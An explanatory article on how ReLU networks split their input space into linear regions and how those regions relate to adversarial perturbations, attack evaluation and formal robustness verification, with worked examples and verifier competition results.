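# Linear regions of ReLU networks and robustness to small input perturbations

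## What is a linear region, and how does a ReLU network divide its input space?

A ReLU network is a common type of artificial neural network whose neurons apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, called linear regions, and on each region its output is a fixed linear function of the input plus a constant. ReLU networks share a weakness with other neural networks, which is that a change to a picture that a person can barely perceive may change the predicted class. The regions and their linear functions fully describe the function a network computes, so the weakness must somehow lie in them. It is harder to determine whether the arrangement of the regions explains the weakness or helps anyone repair it.

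A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies ReLU to the pre-activation and outputs the result. A neuron is on for a given input if its pre-activation is positive, and off otherwise. Neurons that take the same list form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single output is enough, and its sign determines the class.

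Without ReLUs, each layer of the network would be an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and so would the whole network, because a composition of affine functions is affine. ReLUs make the network nonlinear only by switching neurons on or off. A neuron that is on passes its pre-activation along unchanged, and one that is off outputs zero, so the network is affine once we fix which neurons are on. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input. A linear region is a connected set of inputs that share one activation pattern, and the network computes a single affine function on it.

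### A network small enough to draw

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The pre-activations are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

z₃ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1

and the output is f = ReLU(z₃) − 0.5. The prediction is "positive" when f is above zero and "negative" when it is below.

Neuron 1 switches between active and inactive at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and neuron 2 does so at the line x₁ = x₂. Both boundaries are straight lines across the whole plane because first-layer pre-activations are affine functions of the input. They cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges. With three inputs, the boundaries would be planes. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, they would be hyperplanes, which are flat sets with one dimension fewer than the input space.

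Neuron 3 behaves differently because its pre-activation z₃ depends on the outputs of neurons 1 and 2, so the formula for z₃ changes from wedge to wedge. Where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 2, and neuron 3 switches on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. This boundary runs down and to the right from the upper left until it meets x₁ = x₂ at (1, 1). There neuron 2 turns on, z₃ becomes (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 2, and the boundary bends to run straight down along x₁ = 1. At (1, 0) it meets x₁ + x₂ = 1, where neuron 1 turns off, z₃ becomes x₁ − x₂ − 1, and the boundary bends again to run towards the lower left along x₁ − x₂ = 1. In the fourth wedge, neurons 1 and 2 are both off, so z₃ is −1 everywhere and there is no boundary.

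The bent line therefore cuts three of the four wedges in two and misses the fourth, which makes seven regions. Three neurons have eight combinations of on and off, but the one with only neuron 3 on never occurs, because z₃ = −1 when the other two are off.

| Neurons on | Inputs | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ + x₂ < 1, x₁ < x₂ | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 < x₁ + x₂ < 2, x₁ < x₂ | −0.5 |
| 2 | x₁ + x₂ < 1, 0 < x₁ − x₂ < 1 | −0.5 |
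| 1 and 2 | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂, x₁ < 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | x₁ + x₂ > 2, x₁ < x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ + x₂ < 1, x₁ − x₂ > 1 | x₁ − x₂ − 1.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂, x₁ > 1 | 2x₁ − 2.5 |

The same thing happens in networks of any size. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that for almost every choice of weights the first-layer boundaries are hyperplanes, and that a deeper neuron's boundary is flat inside each region of the layers before it. It can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron. Huang (2026) explains the bend in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*. When an earlier neuron turns on, a later neuron's pre-activation changes by a multiple of the earlier one's. At (1, 1), z₃ changes by z₂ = x₁ − x₂. This change is zero on the line x₁ = x₂, so the old and new formulas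 agree there and the boundary has no gap. Away from the line the change is not zero, so the boundary continues at a new angle. Huang also shows that one neuron can produce two surfaces that never touch.

If the bias in z₃ were 0 instead of −1, z₃ would be zero throughout the wedge where neurons 1 and 2 are off, so "the set where z₃ = 0" would include a two-dimensional area. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) avoids this degenerate case by defining a neuron's bent hyperplane as the set of points where the neuron's linear behaviour changes. The two definitions coincide for generic weights.

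The predicted class changes at the decision boundary, where f = 0, or z₃ = 0.5, which is different from all of these lines. It is also a bent line, made of x₁ + x₂ = 2.5, then x₁ = 1.25, then x₁ − x₂ = 1.5, with corners at (1.25, 1.25) and (1.25, −0.25), where it crosses the boundaries of neurons 2 and 1, respectively. As x₁ increases along x₂ = 0.5, the output starts to rise at the region boundary x₁ = 1, but the class doesn't change until x₁ = 1.25. In a larger network, region boundaries and the decision boundary can lie close together or far apart. *SplineCam* (2023) presents a method for drawing both exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) uses such drawings on slices through three training images, with region boundaries in black and the decision boundary in red.

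### The affine map on a region, and the region's shape

Nobody could write out such a table for a network of realistic size, but the affine map on any one region is easy to compute. Number the layers, and let W₁, W₂ and so on be their weight matrices and b₁, b₂ and so on their biases. For a given region let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. It acts as a mask. A network with n hidden layers then computes f(x) = Ax + c on the region, where

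A = Wₙ₊₁ Dₙ Wₙ ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

and c is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by all the masks and weights that come after it. The matrix A is the slope of the network on that region. It equals the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the formula in full and point out that one forward pass through the network is enough to obtain it, at little extra cost.

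In the example, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W₂ is the row (1, 1), and W₃ is the number 1. When all three neurons are on, every mask is an identity matrix and can be dropped, so A = (1, 1)W₁ = (2, 0). The biases add up to −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, which gives f = 2x₁ − 2.5, as in the table. If only neuron 2 is off, D₁ zeroes the second row of W₁ and the slope becomes (1, 1).

The shape of a region follows from the same bookkeeping. Suppose the on/off states of all earlier neurons are fixed. The next neuron's pre-activation is then affine in x, so the condition "this neuron is on" (or off) holds on one side of a hyperplane, that is, on a half-space. Go through the neurons layer by layer and each contributes one half-space. The region is the intersection of them all, N half-spaces for N hidden neurons. An intersection of half-spaces is a convex polytope: its sides are flat, and the straight segment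 between any two of its points stays inside. Convexity also makes the word "connected" in the definition automatic, since a convex set is always in one piece. Some of the half-spaces may be redundant. In the region where neurons 1 and 3 are on, x₁ + x₂ > 2 already implies x₁ + x₂ > 1. (Strict usage reserves "polytope" for bounded shapes and calls the others polyhedra. Only one of the seven regions above is bounded, the triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Papers on neural networks tend to ignore the distinction.)

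Researchers do not all define a linear region the same way. Four rows of the table have the same output, −0.5, so a definition based only on the function could count them as one region, for a total of four instead of seven. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use, two based on activation patterns and four based only on the function. They give a six-neuron network that has seven regions under the first definition and three under the last, and they trace small errors in published work to confusion between definitions. The difference matters less for typical weights than in a toy example. Hanin and Rolnick prove that most activation-pattern regions have distinct slopes, with an exception when an entire layer is off, as happens in the example when its one-neuron second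 layer is off. Activation-pattern regions are practical to work with because one can detect each switch neuron by neuron, but the output may not change across a boundary near a data point.

### Which networks have linear regions

The argument used only the fact that ReLU is continuous and piecewise affine. Any network built from functions with these properties is a continuous piecewise affine (CPA) network. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Networks*, turned this into a general framework. A spline is a function assembled from polynomial pieces that join up smoothly enough, and an affine spline uses pieces of degree one. They observe that many standard layers output the maximum of a few affine functions. ReLU is the maximum of 0 and t, leaky ReLU is the maximum of ηt and t for some small slope η, and the absolute value is the maximum of −t and t. Max-pooling, which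 keeps the largest value in a small patch of an image, is already in this form. Fully connected layers, convolutions and average-pooling are affine. The composition of such layers is an affine spline, and the result covers convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, the last of which use skip connections to add a layer's input to its output.

Each layer in this framework is convex, meaning its graph curves only upwards, but the whole network generally is not, because of negative weights after the first layer. The example has none, so f is convex, which is why the four regions with f = −0.5 together form one convex area.

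Researchers had been counting the linear regions of ReLU networks since 2014, according to the survey by Stargalla and colleagues. Balestriero and Baraniuk later added a common language for many architectures and an interpretation of the slope matrix A. Each row of A acts as a template for one class, and the score for that class is the inner product of the row with the input, plus a constant. The templates change from region to region. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) reviews the decade of research on this spline view.

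Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activation using its mean and spread over a batch of examples. After training, the mean and spread are fixed numbers, so the layer is affine. During training they come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) freeze a reference batch, which makes the network an ordinary continuous piecewise-affine (CPA) function again.

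Many current models are not piecewise affine. Language models commonly use smooth activations such as GELU, which multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Its graph looks like a ReLU with the corner rounded off. A network built from it has no exact linear regions, only zones where the slope changes slowly or quickly. *λ-GELU* (2026) describes a GELU with an adjustable hardness, which controls how sharp the corner is. The hardness can be learned in training and then pushed towards ReLU, partly because verification tools commonly expect ReLU networks. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, instead keep the smooth functions and reinterpret them. They treat ReLU and max-pooling as hard assignments of an input to a region, and the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and softmax as soft assignments, in which an input belongs to several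 regions to different degrees.

A third option is to approximate each smooth activation with a small ReLU network. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) does this for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and requires the outputs of the original and approximate models to agree within ε on a dataset. This suits the paper's purpose of interpreting what a model computes on real text. It is a weak guarantee for robustness because it only covers output values at the data points, while an adversary can exploit the model's slopes and its behavior between those points.

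Attention, the transformer component that mixes information between tokens (the words or word fragments of a text), is generally not piecewise affine. It forms a weighted average of vectors, and the weights come from a softmax, a smooth function of the same inputs. With a single token, the weight is 1 and attention becomes a linear map. Ma and Wolfinger prove that a one-token transformer with piecewise affine activations and no normalisation layers divides its input space into linear regions just as a ReLU network does. Their proof does not apply to more than one token, so for that case they split the computation into a piecewise affine part and a displacement caused by the other tokens. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, consider a softmax so sharp that each query attends to a single token. Attention then divides the space of queries into polyhedral cells. Ordinary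 softmax approximates this behaviour with an error that shrinks exponentially with distance from the cell borders.

Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of an input's activations and divides by their standard deviation, is not affine even after training, because the standard deviation varies with the input. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) proves that this nonlinearity is enough for a network of only linear layers and layer normalisation, with three neurons per layer and enough layers, to fit any labelling of a finite set of examples.

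Researchers still describe these models in terms of regions. Humayun and colleagues count how many pre-activations in a transformer's GELU layers change sign in a small neighbourhood of a data point. The count is well defined, but a sign change in a GELU network marks the middle of a gradual bend, not a border between two affine maps. Results about exact regions therefore carry over only by analogy.

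### Attacks, and how to score robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen to change the prediction. "Small" means that some norm of δ, a measure of its length, is at most a radius ε. The two most common norms are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel of an image move by up to ε. Radii in different norms are not comparable. For example, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. For language models, researchers often perturb the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, because text is discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

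Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. The attack and radius both matter because a weak attack or a tiny radius makes any network look good. A related measure, adversarial consistency, is the share of predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, whether or not they were correct. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) switch to adversarial consistency when their intervention lowers ordinary accuracy so much that robust accuracy becomes hard to interpret.

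The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss, which training tries to minimize, with respect to the input. It then takes a step that increases the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went outside the radius, and repeats. In the ℓ∞ version, each coordinate moves by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. In the example network, f = 0.5 and the slope is (2, 0) at the starting point (1.5, 0.5). With steps of 0.1 and a radius of at least 0.3, PGD lowers x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, and the third step reaches (1.2, 0.5), where f = −0.1 and the class has flipped.

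A reported score depends partly on the attack's settings, so they are worth checking. Humayun and colleagues use ℓ∞ radii from 0.03 to 0.20 and a step size of 0.0156, with 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on other datasets. Ten steps can change a coordinate by at most 0.156, so at the two largest radii, 0.16 and 0.20, a 10-step attack that starts from the original image cannot reach the edge of the allowed range.

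PGD can also fail because the gradient gives it no direction to move. In the example network, neuron 3 is off at (0.9, 0.5), where f = −0.5. The gradient there is zero, so PGD started from that point never moves. With a radius of 0.4, it would report the input as safe, although (1.3, 0.5) is within that radius and has f = 0.1. This is gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make the attack fail while the network remains vulnerable. It is a particular problem for research on linear regions because flattening a network around its data may make the network more robust or may only remove the gradients the attack needs, and PGD alone cannot always distinguish the two. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, is designed to reduce this risk. Two are variants of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and one is a random search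 that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Fahradyan and colleagues use AutoAttack for their main comparisons, at radii from 0.03 for MNIST down to 0.001 for the embeddings of a language model.

Even AutoAttack can miss a perturbation that exists, so robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, because it requires a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. For ReLU networks, such proofs depend directly on the linear regions, because the affine map within each region is easy to analyse and every neuron that might switch within the radius multiplies the cases to check. Croce and colleagues remark that many of the best certification methods work well only when most neurons keep their on/off state under small input changes. They also report that adversarial training, which trains a network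 on attacked inputs, often yields models with vacuous provable bounds, even when those models withstand attacks well. Large regions around the data could therefore make a network easier to certify without making it more robust.

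## How do regions determine the smallest change that flips a prediction?

For a classifier that is affine everywhere, the smallest adversarial perturbation has a simple formula. A ReLU network is affine only within each region, so the formula is right as long as the perturbation stays inside the region where it started. Croce and colleagues therefore compare two distances from an input x: d_B is the distance to the edge of x's region, and d_D is the distance to the decision boundary that the region's affine map would have if it applied to the whole input space. If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Otherwise, no perturbation shorter than d_B changes the prediction.

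### The theorem and its proof

Both quantities are distances to hyperplanes. Take an affine function w·x + b. To bring its value to zero, a perturbation δ must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, so δ has ℓp length at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Some δ attains this length, so the fraction is the ℓp distance from x to the hyperplane. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. This is because when every coordinate may move by ε, the best attack moves each one according to the sign of its weight, which changes the function by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

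On the region that contains x, the pre-activation of each hidden neuron j is an affine function vⱼ·x + aⱼ, which one computes with the same masks as the slope A. The distance to the edge is therefore

d_B(x) = min over all hidden neurons j of |vⱼ·x + aⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖_q.

Including neurons whose half-spaces are redundant does not change the minimum, because their hyperplanes are never closer than the region's boundary. A neuron with vⱼ = 0 has no hyperplane, so the minimum omits it.

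Let r be the predicted class and A_r the row of A that belongs to it. Then

d_D(x) = min over all other classes s of (f_r(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖A_r − A_s‖_q.

The numerator is the margin by which the predicted class leads class s, and the denominator measures how fast a perturbation can reduce it. With a single output, the formula becomes |f(x)| / ‖A‖_q.

Suppose d_D ≤ d_B. All points closer to x than d_D lie in the region, where the network and the affine map agree. The affine map assigns the same class to all of these points, so the network does too. At distance d_D, the affine map reaches a tie between two classes at a point in the region or on its edge, so the network has the same tie there. Hence d_D is exact. Now suppose d_B < d_D. All points closer to x than d_B lie in the region, and the affine map assigns them all the same class, so the network does too. The argument does not extend past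 d_B, because a different affine map can apply there.

The examples below use three points in the seven-region network, whose output is f = 2x₁ − 2.5 when all three neurons are on. Distances are in ℓ2.

| Point | Output f | d_D | d_B | True distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1.9) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | −0.5 | infinite | 0.1 | 0.35 |

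At (1.5, 0.75) all neurons are on and the slope is (2, 0), so d_D = 0.5/2 = 0.25. The pre-activations are 1.25, 0.75 and 1. Dividing them by the lengths of their gradients, √2, √2 and 2, gives 0.88, 0.53 and 0.5, so d_B = 0.5. Since d_D < d_B, the theorem applies in its exact form, and the nearest point of the decision boundary is (1.25, 0.75).

The point (2, 1.9) lies in the same region but is close to neuron 2's boundary, x₁ = x₂, so d_B = 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07. The affine map predicts a flip at (1.25, 1.9), 0.75 away, but that point is across neuron 2's boundary, where the slope is (1, 1) and the output is still 0.65. The nearest point where the class changes is the corner (1.25, 1.25), √(0.75² + 0.65²) ≈ 0.99 away. The guarantee of 0.07 is correct, but it is only about one fourteenth of that distance.

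At (0.9, 0.5), where PGD got stuck, the slope is zero and d_D is infinite, but the class changes at a distance of 0.35. So when d_D exceeds d_B, it can be too small or too large, and it is not a safe radius on its own.

In ordinarily trained networks, the exact case (d_D ≤ d_B) almost never occurs. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer, Croce and colleagues found that the condition held in ℓ2 for 0.02% of test images on MNIST, 0.37% on Fashion-MNIST and 1.12% on a set of German traffic signs. For convolutional networks, the share was 0.00% on all three. So for nearly every image, the theorem gives only d_B, which is tiny because the regions are small.

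Exact distances, where available, can be used to evaluate attacks. For one network that Croce and colleagues trained to have large regions, the theorem gave the exact ℓ2 distance for 12,596 of 12,630 traffic-sign images. They compared these distances with the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method that searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The attack's perturbation was at least 10% longer than necessary on 2,330 images, and in the worst case it exceeded the minimum by 235%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, about ten times as long as the 1,701 seconds for the theorem-based calculation.

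### Large regions are neither sufficient nor necessary

A large d_B guarantees a large safe radius only if d_D is also large, so the theorem does not imply that larger regions give more robustness.

A linear classifier is the extreme case, with no ReLUs and a single region that fills the whole input space, so d_B is infinite and d_D is always exact. Suppose it takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, each between 0 and 1, gives each pixel a weight of +1 or −1, and outputs 10 for some image. Changing one pixel moves the output by at most 1, so no single pixel can flip the prediction. But the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 784, so the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 10/784, or about 0.013. Shifting every pixel by slightly over one per cent of its range is therefore enough to flip the prediction. With n weights of this size, the distance for a given output shrinks as 1/n, which is why high-dimensional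 inputs are a problem even for a classifier with a single region.

Two networks with identical partitions can differ in robustness at the same point. In the seven-region network, changing the output bias from −0.5 to −0.99 moves none of the region boundaries, because the output has no ReLU, so d_B at (1.5, 0.75) is still 0.5. But the output there falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the distance to the decision boundary falls fifty-fold, from 0.25 to 0.005.

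For the converse, take a network with one input and a thousand small kinks:

f(x) = x + 0.0001 × [ReLU(x − 0.001) + ReLU(x − 0.002) + … + ReLU(x − 1)].

(One more neuron that stays on over the range of interest can supply the x term.) Between 0 and 1 the regions are 0.001 wide. At x = 0.5005 the edge of the region is 0.0005 away, but the class changes at x = 0, about a thousand times farther. The kinks have little effect on d_D because each changes the slope by only 0.0001, and the slope stays between 1 and 1.1 over the whole interval. d_D is 0.489, within about 2% of the true distance, although the theorem doesn't certify it.

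These cases suggest what to measure instead. Follow a straight path from x to x + δ. The margin at the end equals the margin at the start plus the contributions of the regions on the way, each of which is the region's slope applied to the piece of δ that lies in it. Write m for the margin over some class, s for the dual norm of its slope at x, and J for the largest amount by which the slope differs from this anywhere within radius ρ, also in the dual norm. A perturbation of length ρ can then lower the margin by at most (s + J)ρ, so the class cannot flip while

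ρ < m / (s + J).

In the thousand-kink network, m = 0.513, s = 1.05 and J = 0.05 for any radius up to 0.5, so the inequality proves a safe radius of 0.466. At the same point, d_B gives a safe radius of 0.0005.

The number and size of the regions affect this bound only through J. When a path crosses the boundary of neuron j, the slope of the margin changes by uⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation and uⱼ is the weight of the neuron's output on the margin through the later layers. A boundary with a small uⱼ barely affects the function, while one with a large uⱼ can make a gentle slope steep. The robustness of a prediction depends on the margin, its slope and how much the slope changes across boundaries. The locations of the boundaries do not directly measure any of these, though they may correlate with them in trained networks.

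### Walking from region to region

When d_B is too small to be useful, we can search beyond the region's edge. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) do this in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* with an algorithm called GeoCert. They prove that the regions form a polyhedral complex, which means that two regions that touch always meet in a common face of both, and GeoCert relies on this property. A small region therefore never borders on just part of a larger region's side. They also show that, for almost all weights, exactly one neuron switches between two regions that share a side.

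The outer surface of a general union of polytopes can have a huge number of flat pieces, which can make it slow to search, but in a polyhedral complex each piece is a side of one of the polytopes. GeoCert can therefore explore outwards from x, keeping a list of the sides it has seen, sorted by distance from x. It repeatedly takes the nearest side off the list. If this side is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the exact size of the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the region behind the side and adds that region's sides to the list, along with any piece of the decision boundary inside it.

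Starting from (2, 1.9) in the seven-region network, GeoCert lists the boundary of neuron 2 at distance 0.07, a piece of the decision boundary at 0.99, and two farther sides of the starting region. It then crosses the boundary of neuron 2 into the region where only neurons 1 and 3 are on. The nearest piece of the decision boundary there meets the first piece at the corner (1.25, 1.25), which is also 0.99 away. Nothing left on the list is closer, so 0.99 is the true distance to the decision boundary, and GeoCert doesn't need to examine the other five regions.

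At every point in the search, the distance to the nearest side on the list is a proven safe radius, so stopping early still gives a guarantee, usually a better one than d_B. Solvers that check one fixed radius lack this advantage because they are normally restarted from scratch for each new radius. However, finding the distance to each side requires solving an optimisation problem, a linear program in ℓ∞ or a quadratic one in ℓ2, and a region can have as many sides as the network has neurons. Jordan and colleagues avoid some of this work by skipping neurons that provably cannot switch within the radius of interest.

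*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, an algorithm that reduces the work further by using the fact that each layer subdivides the pieces cut by the layers before it. LayerCert searches the coarse first-layer pieces in order of distance and subdivides a piece only when it reaches that piece. If a quickly computed bound shows that a coarse piece contains no decision boundary within the radius, LayerCert discards the piece and all the regions inside it.

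Lim and colleagues tested both algorithms on small networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. With three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 linear programs per image and took 212 seconds, while LayerCert with its full set of bounds solved 613 and took 23 seconds. With three layers of 50 neurons, only 150 in total, every variant of both algorithms hit the 30-minute limit on at least one of the 100 images. They bound the total computation by the number of regions times the computation needed to solve one optimisation problem, and the number of regions grows too large.

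### Splitting on neurons that can switch

Most verifiers start with the whole ball of allowed perturbations and divide it only where necessary, rather than visiting regions one at a time. They usually use linear bound propagation, which *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes in full as a basis for a cryptographic version.

Suppose a verifier has shown that a neuron's pre-activation z stays between l and u for every input in the ball. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off. Such a neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as an affine function with no loss. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope α = u/(u − l):

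αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ αz − αl.

Working backwards from the output, the method replaces each unstable ReLU with whichever line preserves a lower bound. The result is a single affine function of the input, w·x + b, that lies below the margin throughout the ball. If the ball has centre x₀ and radius ε, the function's minimum over the ball is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q, with the same dual norm as in d_D. A positive minimum proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the lines may have been too loose.

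In the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.9 around the earlier point (2, 1.9), neuron 1 is always on. Neuron 2 is unstable, with a pre-activation between −1.17 and 1.37, so α = 0.54. Using the lower line for neuron 2, the output is at least 0.008 everywhere in the ball, so a single pass proves that the prediction doesn't change within radius 0.9. The theorem about one region proved this only for radius 0.07. At radius 0.95 the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.07, which proves nothing, although the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.99.

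Branch and bound deals with the cases that remain open. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes it as a tree whose root is the original question. Each split divides a question in two according to whether a chosen neuron is on or off. In the example, the solver splits on neuron 2. Where the neuron is on, the remaining part of the ball has x₁ ≥ x₂, and the output is at least 0.06. Where it is off, the output is at least 0.056. Both bounds are positive, so the radius of 0.95 is proved. In a larger network, the solver bounds each branch again, closes those with a positive bound and splits the others. Once it has fixed every neuron, the network is a single affine map and the question is easy to answer. The method therefore always finds an answer given enough time, but with N neurons there may be 2^N combinations to settle. *Learning to Split* notes that a solver need not split on stable neurons,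 which speeds up verification significantly.

Mixed-integer programming applies the same logic using general-purpose optimisation software. Each unstable neuron gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, while a stable neuron needs none. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), an earlier solver, Reluplex, first tries to repair violated ReLU constraints one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after a set number of unsuccessful repairs.

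### Why exact checking is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for verification could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and nobody knows of such an algorithm.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that illustrates the reason by turning 3-SAT problems into questions about ReLU networks with one hidden layer. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "a or b or not c". If an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Subtracting the neurons for all the clauses from 1 gives an output that reaches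 1 only if every clause holds.

The inputs may take values between 0 and 1, and setting every input to one half satisfies the clause above. Two more neurons per variable can rule out these intermediate values. The expression ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 0.5) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second output can add up these expressions and reject any input that makes the sum positive. The formula has a solution exactly when some input in the cube passes both tests. That cube is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5, and for each variable, the boundary of one neuron passes through this centre.

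NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so some instances can still be solved. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 instances of this benchmark, with up to 100 variables each. However, Lim and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest perturbation to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) describe a trade-off for practitioners between exact methods, which may take exponential time, and fast relaxations, which may give loose certificates.

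Region boundaries near the data make this trade-off worse. A first-layer neuron is unstable within a ball of radius ε exactly when its hyperplane is less than ε from the centre. If k neurons are unstable, up to 2^k on/off patterns can occur in the ball, and the linear bounds on each unstable ReLU loosen the overall bound. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how many boundaries cross the ball, while d_B measures only the distance to the nearest one. Croce and colleagues identify unstable neurons as the main thing that slows mixed-integer solvers, which is why training that increases d_B also speeds up verification.

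Slower verification need not mean a less robust network. The clearest demonstration is ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, included it among that year's benchmarks, and it returned in 2026. A simple identity shows why such rewriting is possible:

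z = τ + ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) for every z and every constant τ.

Two neurons can replace one that is always on, with their shared boundary at any chosen value τ of its pre-activation. The slope is the same on both sides of this boundary. The rewritten network gives the same output for every input, so its robustness is identical, but proving that robustness is harder because a verifier has more cases to consider. In 2026, two of the strongest tools solved all 120 instances despite the added neurons, while a deliberately simple tool that never splits the problem into cases solved 43%.

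### What current verifiers can handle

The competition grew from eight teams in 2025 to thirteen ranked tools in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The simple tool without splitting found 544 proofs, so one pass of bound propagation is not enough to prove most of the properties that hold.

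The overall score hides large differences between networks. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million parameters | 139 | 38 | 23 |
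| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16, by far the largest network here. But some of those questions allow a change to only one pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, and the allowed change is only 1/255 per pixel value, but they contain softmax as well as ReLU, so splitting on neurons does not reduce them to affine maps. The designers removed the easy cases from the transformer and image benchmarks, so the shares in the table understate how many ordinary test images a verifier could handle.

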